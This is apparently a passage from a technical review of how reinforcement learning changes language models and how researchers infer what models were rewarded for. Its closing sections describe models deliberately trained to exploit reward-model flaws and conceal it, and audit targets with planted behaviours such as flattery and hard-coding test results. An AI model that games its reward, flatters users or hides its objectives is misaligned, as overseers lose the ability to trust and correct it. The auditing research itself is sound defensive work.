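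Here x is the residual stream at one layer, and the first line centres and rescales it. The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, gives each of 12,288 features a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, giving the feature activations z. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices to bring x̂ as close as possible to x̃.

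For example, suppose there are four features, TopK keeps two, and the scores are 2.0, 0.3, 1.1 and −0.5. Then z is (2.0, 0, 1.1, 0), and the reconstruction is 2.0 times the first direction plus 1.1 times the third, plus the constant b_dec.

Because only 32 features can describe any one token, the autoencoder does best when each feature captures something that recurs in the text. Researchers name the features after training by looking at the tokens on which each one is most active. Du and colleagues' autoencoder leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so reinforcement learning could change something in that remainder without affecting any feature.

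### Comparing features across models

If researchers compare two models by training an autoencoder on each and looking for features that only one model has, most of the differences they find could come from the autoencoders. Feature numbering is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one autoencoder is unrelated to feature 500 in the other. Matching features by direction is also unreliable. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features.

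One remedy is a shared dictionary. Du and colleagues pooled activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints (copies saved during training), trained one autoencoder on the pool, and froze it. Each feature then has the same direction throughout training, and its drift is

Δ = (average activation at the last checkpoint) − (average activation in the base model).

Chen and colleagues use a simpler version, with an autoencoder trained only on the base model. Such an autoencoder may fail to represent a concept that first appears during later training.

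The other remedy is a crosscoder, which encodes several models together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, built one for three models: a base model, a version trained with SFT and a version trained with reinforcement learning. All three read the same text, and the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σᵢ W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b_enc)

â⁽ⁱ⁾ = W_dec⁽ⁱ⁾ f + b_dec⁽ⁱ⁾

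where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the activation of model i and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The models share one list of feature activations, f, but each has its own direction for every feature. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty, which is each feature's activation times the combined length of its three directions. If a feature helps to reconstruct only one model, the penalty shrinks its directions for the other two towards zero.

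The lengths therefore indicate which model a feature belongs to. Shi and colleagues turn them into an attribution score, which for the reinforcement learning model is

‖w_RL‖ / (‖w_base‖ + ‖w_SFT‖ + ‖w_RL‖),

with length measured as the sum of absolute values. A feature that all three models use equally scores one third for each. If the lengths are 1, 1 and 2, the last model's score is 0.5.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies one to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B after aligning their tokens. However, the penalty can create false differences. Chen and colleagues cite work by Minder and others showing that crosscoders with a simple penalty of this kind can produce features that wrongly appear unique to the fine-tuned model.

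### A small change, mostly to layout

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints. They rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. About ten features accounted for most of the drift, which was concentrated near the output. The largest drift in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the layer they studied most closely.

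The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that weakened were active on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting text. When the researchers picked features whose activation rose with the training reward, they again found mostly features active on line breaks and section marks. The features that grew most in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were similar.

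Du and colleagues conclude that short training mainly changes how the model lays out its reasoning. "Layout" describes some of these features only loosely, since more operators could also mean more explicit calculation. The result may also be specific to this reward, which gave nothing for a correct answer outside the wrapper. The starting model used the wrapper only 9% of the time, so learning to use it was the easiest way to increase its reward.

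### Adding the features to the base model

A feature can grow stronger during training without affecting the model's answers. Steering tests this by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the base model at layer 27:

x′ = x + α × (sum of the features' directions)

where α sets the strength. They graded every answer in two ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the wrapper, as the reward did, while lenient accuracy ignores the format.

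| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, α = 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Base, α = 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base, α = 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Base, α = 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At a steering strength of α = 10, the steered base model matched the trained one on all three measures, within the margin of error. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak, and stronger steering broke the model. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the share of answers in the wrapper, and it rose mainly because more answers were in the wrapper. In one example, the base model correctly got 7 but left out the wrapper tags, while the trained model did almost the same arithmetic and included them.

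In the table, strict accuracy rose by 14.2 points with steering and 12.5 with reinforcement learning, so steering recovered 114% of the gain, not the roughly 80% that Du and colleagues state in their summary. Lenient accuracy rose by 5.8 points with steering and 3.3 with training, but both changes are well within the margin of error, so a percentage would mean little. Steering mainly recovered the model's ability to present answers in a form that the grader accepts. This short training run barely changed lenient accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about how much mathematical ability training added.

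Training had seemed to level off as Du and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate. But when they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test, and 98.3% of answers were in the wrapper. Strict accuracy was also 40.8%. It would have been about 30% (0.300 × 0.983) if only the wrapper had improved, so roughly 11 points came from getting more answers right. The layout changes also came earlier, with about 86% of the total strengthening of features occurring in the first 50 steps.

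A model can give more correct answers after reinforcement learning without becoming able to solve new kinds of problem. In a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the researchers found 29 school maths problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model. A single answer was correct 23.5% of the time, and every problem had at least one correct answer among its 64. This agrees with the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, though 29 fairly easy problems cannot settle the wider dispute over whether it also teaches new abilities.

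Worked examples in the prompt improved a base model's accuracy almost as much as reinforcement learning did on easy problems, but much less on harder ones. On GSM8K, the easier benchmark, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 74.8% with examples and to 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, it rose from 36.0% to 45.2% with examples and to 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

### Removing features

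Ablation removes a feature's contribution to see whether a behaviour suffers. This tests whether the model needs the feature for that behaviour, whereas steering tests whether the feature is enough to produce it.

Du and colleagues tested a group of features that seemed to be involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2% and on MATH-500 from 20.8% to 11.7%. Removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the arithmetic group had little effect on tests of logic, science and general knowledge. The trained model therefore relies on these features for arithmetic in particular.

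Yet adding these features to the base model did not reproduce the benefit of training. Holding them at a fixed level worked best, raising accuracy by 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active as the trained model generated text but faded in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the model has to sustain the computation from step to step, which a constant intervention cannot do. The ablation result does not show that reinforcement learning created the arithmetic features, because the base model may depend on them too.

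Format and ability were also separable in a study of tool use. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Amplifying one of the trained model's reserved features 32-fold raised the share of prompts on which it named a correct tool by 65 percentage points, in a test of 40 prompts. With an ordinary crosscoder, a similar effect required 33 features.

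They steered the model that already had the training, so the result does not show that one feature can give a base model the skill. Encoding and reconstructing the base model's activations with the crosscoder raised the rate at which the model named a correct tool from zero to 6.8% on average. But the base model never produced the required call format, and the features that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text mostly detected parts of that format.

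Even without steering, replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's score from 19% to an average of 50.1%. An intervention through a crosscoder can therefore change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the chosen feature, so its effect needs to be compared with that of reconstruction alone.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

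Shi and colleagues trained two versions of each base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one by GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, and the other by SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-4B's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 78.5% to 89.5%, while SFT lowered it to 51.8%. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT.

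In the crosscoders, most features were shared with the base model after both SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT, however, produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, and it nearly eliminated some base features. Far fewer features changed in either way under reinforcement learning. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in the three-model crosscoder.

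This comparison uses the same problems for both, but the rest of the training differs. The SFT models imitated another model's text and had a learning rate 50 times higher, so part of the difference could come from the source of the text or the size of the updates. The reward may not be the main cause of the difference, as with the number of changed weights.

Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 most distinctive features during training. Under SFT, many features stayed in the top 50. Under reinforcement learning, the list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end of training, which Shi and colleagues interpret as continued exploration. A simpler possible explanation is that reinforcement learning creates few distinctive features, so small errors reshuffle the ranking. The comparison also relies on separately trained crosscoders, whose features are hard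 to match.

They then looked for features that help the reinforcement learning model on tasks outside mathematics. For each of five question sets, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and picked the features that were much more active in the trained model. Fifty features met this criterion on all five sets for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers set these features to zero in the trained model and to a fixed high value in the base model. The table gives the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points.

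| Task | Answer options | Zeroed, Qwen3-4B | Zeroed, Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified, Qwen3-4B | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| SciQ | 4 | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| PIQA | 2 | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues chose the features without using PIQA, a test of physical common sense. They conclude that a small set of features controls generalisation across tasks.

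The accuracy changes are weaker evidence for that than they appear. The researchers chose only questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, so an intervention could only raise the base model's accuracy and lower the trained model's. Making the base model guess at random would have raised its accuracy by 25 points on a test with four options and by 50 on PIQA. The gains on SciQ are clearly larger than guessing would produce, but those on PIQA are smaller. Unlike Du and colleagues, Shi and colleagues report no comparison with random features. The results also don't show how the interventions would affect questions that the base model already answered correctly.

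### The strength of internal connections

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, did not use a dictionary of features. They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are its attention and feed-forward blocks. An edge links one block's output, O, to the input of a later block, H. Its importance is the change in the model's loss if that output no longer reached that input, which they estimated for all edges at once:

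importance ≈ −(gradient of the loss at H) · O

If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the output is (3, 1), the estimated change in loss from removing the edge is −(0.6 − 0.1) = −0.5. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. The researchers used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly and at similar length.

The study compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training. The results below are for GSM8K and use only the first part of each answer, up to half the average length. Strength is the average size of the importance scores, and entropy measures how varied those sizes are.

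| Training | Change in strength | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath with GRPO | +13% | 0.137 | 0.323 |
| Mistral with PPO | +20% | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 with DPO | −1% | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Zhang and colleagues found stronger and more varied edges in another GRPO pair too, though memory limits meant they could test it only on shorter excerpts. They conclude that online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just written, makes the model use more internal pathways. They attribute DPO's weaker effect to its reliance on answers collected beforehand.

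The trend is less uniform than that conclusion implies. On College Math, GRPO strengthened DeepSeekMath's edges only at the longest of four excerpt lengths. DPO increased entropy on GSM8K at every length, but reduced it on College Math at three of the four. The comparison also included only one DPO pair, with its own base model and data, so the contrast may not be due to the algorithm.

These results do not contradict the finding of a small change in features. Many edges could strengthen slightly while only a few features drift a lot, and the studies measured different models on different text.

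### What happens when the training is repeated

Most of these comparisons use one model per training recipe and attribute its differences from the base model to the training method. Chen and colleagues asked how much two models would differ if only the random seed changed between training runs.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, using SFT, DPO and GRPO several times each. They then gave each model 500 passages of general text and recorded its features at layers 14 and 22. For every pair of features, one from each layer, they multiplied the two activations and averaged the product over the passages. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages form the model's graph. The distance between two graphs is

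D = 1 − (pairs in both graphs) / (pairs in either graph).

If two graphs share 9,800 of their 10,000 pairs, there are 10,200 pairs in total, and D = 1 − 9,800/10,200, or about 0.039.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the rerun range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
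| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

A run counts as outside the range if it is further from the base model than any two reruns are from each other. Two SFT runs that differed only in their seed were more than half as far apart as either was from the base model. SFT still had a clear effect beyond this noise, as it did on Llama 3.1 8B and when the researchers increased the SFT reruns on Qwen to 20.

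The number of reruns limits how strong the evidence can be. If training only added noise, the base model would be like one more run, and any of the k + 1 models could have been the one that differed from the rest. Even if all k runs fall outside the range, the probability of that happening by chance can be as high as 1/(k + 1), however large the distance. With four reruns, this bound is 1 in 5, and reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 reruns.

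The test could not distinguish GRPO's effect on internal features from variation between reruns, even though GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems by about 36 percentage points. However, the test used general text, and a version using the training task was too noisy to detect even SFT's effect. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a modified reward, which may have widened the range of results.

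Failing to detect a change is not evidence that GRPO changed nothing. A distance of 0.036 from the base model means about 180 of the 10,000 pairs were replaced. If each run had replaced a different 180, two runs would have been about twice as far from each other as from the base model. The two distances were about equal, so the runs must have replaced many of the same pairs. The overlap could be a shared effect of training, or those pairs may have been so close to the cutoff that almost any change would have displaced them.

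Rebuilding the graph of one unchanged model on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as changing the training seed did. Chen and colleagues originally reported that more DPO runs fell outside the range as training went on. When they rebuilt all the graphs on the same hardware, 3 of 4 runs fell outside it at 12 steps, 1 of 4 at 29 steps and 3 of 4 at 60 steps, and they withdrew the claim.

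At layer 22, 1% of the active features accounted for 42.9% of the total connection weight in the GRPO model and 42.7% in the base model. Without the base model for comparison, an investigator could have mistaken this concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning.

### Which findings the rerun test affects

The test supports the broad contrast that Shi and colleagues found, since SFT also had the larger effect here. It weakens their more detailed account of reinforcement learning. With one run per method for each base model, the few features that seem specific to reinforcement learning, and their turnover during training, could be ordinary variation between runs.

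Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much their results vary between reruns either, so it is unclear whether a 13% increase in strength is large. The overall trend is less likely to be due to chance because it appears in three pairs trained with different recipes, but the DPO result lacks this support because it comes from a single pair. Chen and colleagues call Zhang and colleagues' study the sharpest apparent conflict with their own result, but accept that heavier reinforcement learning may have effects that their light training did not.

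Du and colleagues' drift results are somewhat less likely to be particular to one training run, because they compared several. Across four algorithms, the drift of all features had an average correlation of 0.42 between runs, and the correlation was positive for every pair. Features that weakened were more consistent across runs than those that strengthened. Because the runs used different algorithms, they do not show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

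With suitable controls, the steering and ablation results show what a feature does in the model under study, whether or not another run would change the same features. The rerun test also does not affect the finding that the base model could already solve all 29 problems, because that finding came from the model's answers and not its activations. Chen and colleagues exclude long mathematical training of larger models from their conclusions, so the test does not show how much that kind of reinforcement learning changes a model's features.

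## Working out what a model was rewarded for

A model's behaviour can look arbitrary until one knows what its training rewarded. Du and colleagues knew the reward behind their mathematics model's changes in layout because they had written it. But often the reward has many parts, is itself a neural network, or is unknown to the investigator.

### Splitting a reward into named parts

Designers often build a reward by adding several parts. A driving agent might earn points for safety and for speed:

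R(s, a) = R_safety(s, a) + R_speed(s, a)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the action value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_speed(s, a)

Both parts must be calculated as if the agent continues with its usual policy after action a. If the safety part were calculated for the safest possible driving from then on, and the speed part for the fastest, their sum would be higher than any single policy could achieve.

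Suppose a car is approaching a junction and the agent has learned these values:

| Action | Safety | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | +8 | −3 | +5 |
| Accelerate | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| Advantage of braking | +12 | −9 | +3 |

The totals show that the agent prefers braking by 3 points, and the parts explain this preference, since a 12-point advantage in safety outweighs a 9-point loss of speed.

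Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether such numbers help people understand an agent. Their 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game, choosing one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decision points. The agent had a separate network for each of six reward types, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. One group saw bars showing the six values for every action, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game.

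Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

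The bars also showed that the agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for attacking friendly units, even though it never attacked one if it had any other choice. Its learning algorithm had estimated the value of a policy that sometimes acts at random to explore, so the estimates still included accidental attacks after exploration had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars.

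The explanations were less useful for predicting the agent's next move. No group was consistently best, and at three decision points the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants with both explanations complained that there was too much to take in.

The bars are also only as accurate as the networks that produce them. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on agents with decomposed rewards, a saliency map for one part of the action value highlighted the scoreboard, which displays the effect of past rewards but does not cause future ones. Someone also has to name the parts. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns them without names. In the submarine game Seaquest, one part seemed to concern refilling oxygen and the other shooting sharks,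 but the researchers inferred this from saliency maps, which Atrey and colleagues have shown to be unreliable without further tests.

Decomposing the reward doesn't help when it has only one part, as when a coding model gets 1 point if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

### Reward models with readable scores

In RLHF the reward comes from a reward model, so that network needs explaining too. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score r, and training fits the scores to people's choices with the formula

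P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If a reward model scores response A 2 points higher than response B, it predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. A's higher score could come from its accuracy, politeness or length.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built an early reward model with separate scores, called ArmoRM. It rates an answer on 19 named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines the ratings:

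R = Σᵢ gᵢ · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

Here rᵢ is the rating for attribute i. A small network computes the weights gᵢ from the prompt. They are never negative and add up to 1, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. Most of the ratings rose with length, so the researchers set the correction λᵢ to make each corrected rating uncorrelated with verbosity on one reference dataset. The corrected ratings may still correlate with verbosity on other text.

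ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model whose network it reused. ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings, so the gain does not show that readable scores alone make a reward model better.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that only ArmoRM's last step is readable, because an opaque network still produces each rating, and that detailed ratings are expensive. Their model, SARM, needs only ordinary preference pairs. It runs an answer through the first half of a language model, converts the activations at the last token into sparse autoencoder features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those features. A developer can change what the model rewards by editing a weight. When the researchers did this for some safety features, scores shifted as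 intended on the target data and hardly moved elsewhere.

Even a sparse explanation can be long. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SARM keeps up to 192 of about 65,000 features for each answer, so a complete explanation of one score could have 192 terms. The features' labels can also be puzzling. *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a similar reward model, lists the ten strongest features for judging truthfulness. Four concern whether a statement is correct, but another is labelled as joking and pranks.

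*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides the reward among 20 small experts and describes each one from the examples the model sends it. One expert handles requests for advice on a personal, professional or academic challenge. That description identifies the requests the expert covers, but a developer would still need to find out which answers it gives high scores.

### Searching for the best and worst answers

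Running a reward model takes so little compute that researchers can score every possible short answer to a prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

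Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked entries were mostly violent words and slurs, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalise these words themselves because they appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

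They then compared the models' rankings with one from a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked thousands of things, people and concepts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. ArmoRM gave odd results despite its named attributes, such as ranking the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first as the greatest thing, person or concept.

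Developers train reward models on full answers to ordinary requests, so one-word answers to a strange question may reveal quirks that rarely matter in use. But at least one of the differences persisted in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, in which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data. Those built on Llama still favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The base models' own word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training. A reward model's values therefore come partly from its base model, not only from the people whose choices it learned to predict.

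### What preference data reward

Another option is to examine the human choices directly. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with pairs of answers to the same prompt. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences. About four features are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and they test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

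Across seven datasets, predicting people's choices from these few features gave about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model gave. In one dataset, where annotators had explained some of their choices, an active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The datasets often reward opposite behaviors. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers commonly mix such datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory preferences about safety.

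Movva and colleagues tested what the LMArena finding meant for training by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, far below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained on the swapped data picked it in 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. This is good evidence that the preferences in those pairs were a cause of the low safety score.

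Other features are harder to interpret. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that these answers lost points because the users had not asked about sustainability. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere. The method also leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in maths and coding, because its text representations are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

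*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses language models to condense preference data into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which the list of principles missed.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Outsiders usually have neither the reward model nor the preference data. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Researchers developed it in robotics, where they can record an expert's movements but not the expert's goals.

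In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used PPO to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to them. They paired non-toxic outputs from each trained model with toxic outputs from the original, and fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to score the non-toxic text higher. The rewards recovered from the two models classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the reward model used in training.

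This task is much easier than an auditor's because the researchers already knew that the reward concerned toxicity and sorted the examples accordingly. Almost any successful fit would therefore separate toxic from non-toxic text. Also, a recovered reward that classifies better than the original is not a copy of it. *IR³* (2026) aims at the harder case by reconstructing the objective of a model trained with RLHF as a separate network, then breaking that network into features to look for signs of reward hacking.

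Cognitive scientists have a related method for people, which specifies the competing goals in advance and estimates only their weights. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech by Yoon and others. In a typical scenario, someone bakes a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses among eight replies, four descriptive words and their negations. The probability of reply u is proportional to

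exp(α · (ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre)).

U_inf is high if the listener can work out the true rating from the reply, and U_soc is high if the reply implies a good rating. U_pre is high if the reply makes the speaker appear to strike the intended balance between honesty and kindness. The weights ω measure how much each goal matters, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. People who try to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose a true but gentle reply, such as "not amazing".

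Murthy and colleagues gave these scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and estimated the weights from their replies. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative than on being kind. Telling the models to be kind or informative moved the weights in the expected direction, and by more than in people.

The researchers also followed eight training runs, which combined two base models, two preference datasets and two algorithms, DPO and PPO. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, in line with what Christian and colleagues found for reward models.

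In the tests on commercial models, the fitted weights predicted held-out replies with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The fitted weights are therefore somewhat informative, though random weights are an easy baseline to beat. The fitted weights also describe the replies as if a speaker were balancing these three goals, but a network could produce the same replies without computing any of them.

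### Many rewards for one behaviour

Every method that infers a reward from behaviour has to deal with the fact that many rewards explain the same choices. Suppose an observer sees only that the car in the earlier example brakes. The true values, 5 for braking and 2 for accelerating, explain this, but so do the values for safety alone, 8 and −4, and a reward that gives a point for touching the brake pedal. Doubling both values or adding 100 to each would not change the choice either.

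The observer needs a situation in which the candidate rewards favor different actions. Watching the car brake at the same junction again would not help. On an empty road, braking might gain only 2 points of safety and still lose 9 of speed, so an agent that values both would accelerate, while one that values only safety would brake.

A language model provides more information than a single choice, because an investigator with access to the network can read the probability of every answer. In an idealised version of RLHF, where training fully maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, Christian and colleagues' follow-up gives the reward for answer y to prompt x as

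r(x, y) = β · ln(π_trained(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + c(x),

where β is the strength of the penalty and c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the base model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1, the first answer's reward must be ln 4, or about 1.39 points, higher than the second's. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit, and so do 101.39 and 100. If β is unknown, so is the size of the gap. The formula can therefore rank the answers to one prompt but cannot reveal which of two prompts offered more reward, and real training runs stop well short of the ideal.

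We can tell whether a coding model was rewarded for correct fixes or for passing tests only by giving it a task whose tests accept a wrong fix.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, so the best test of these methods is a model deliberately trained to have a known objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made such a model at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained it on documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to conceal this. The model also exploited flaws that the documents described but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just a set of specific habits.

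Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to draw out revealing answers. The fourth team could only prompt the model. With so few teams, it is unclear how much the weights helped and how much the data did. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited.

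People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or hard-coding test results. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent questioned a model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Each result below covers all 56 models, with 16 attempts per model.

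| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to the network's internals. Text completion asks the model to continue a passage outside the usual chat format. User persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. A second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for all three. When the agent had to write its own prompts, none of the three tools improved on ordinary chat.

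Tools that read or alter activations helped the agent mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confessions. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they made the agent slightly worse. For example, honesty steering led models to admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

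This ranking may not hold for other models or investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and others in which prompting alone could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. AuditBench's behaviours also come from narrow fine-tuning on examples or documents rather than from a reward, and may be easier to find than objectives that emerge gradually during reinforcement learning.

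Sometimes the tools found the right evidence but the agent did not use it. For a model trained to hard-code test results, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests.

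## Written reasoning as an explanation

AuditBench's agent had to question each model to work out why it behaved as it did. Many current models also write a chain of thought before they answer, which looks like the model's own explanation. For the coding model with the broken date reader, it might contain a plan to repair the code or to store the expected results. An investigator can read it without a surrogate or a sparse autoencoder. But the reward in RLVR usually depends only on the final answer, so training does not directly reward the model for making the text complete or true.

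### When a model has to write its steps down

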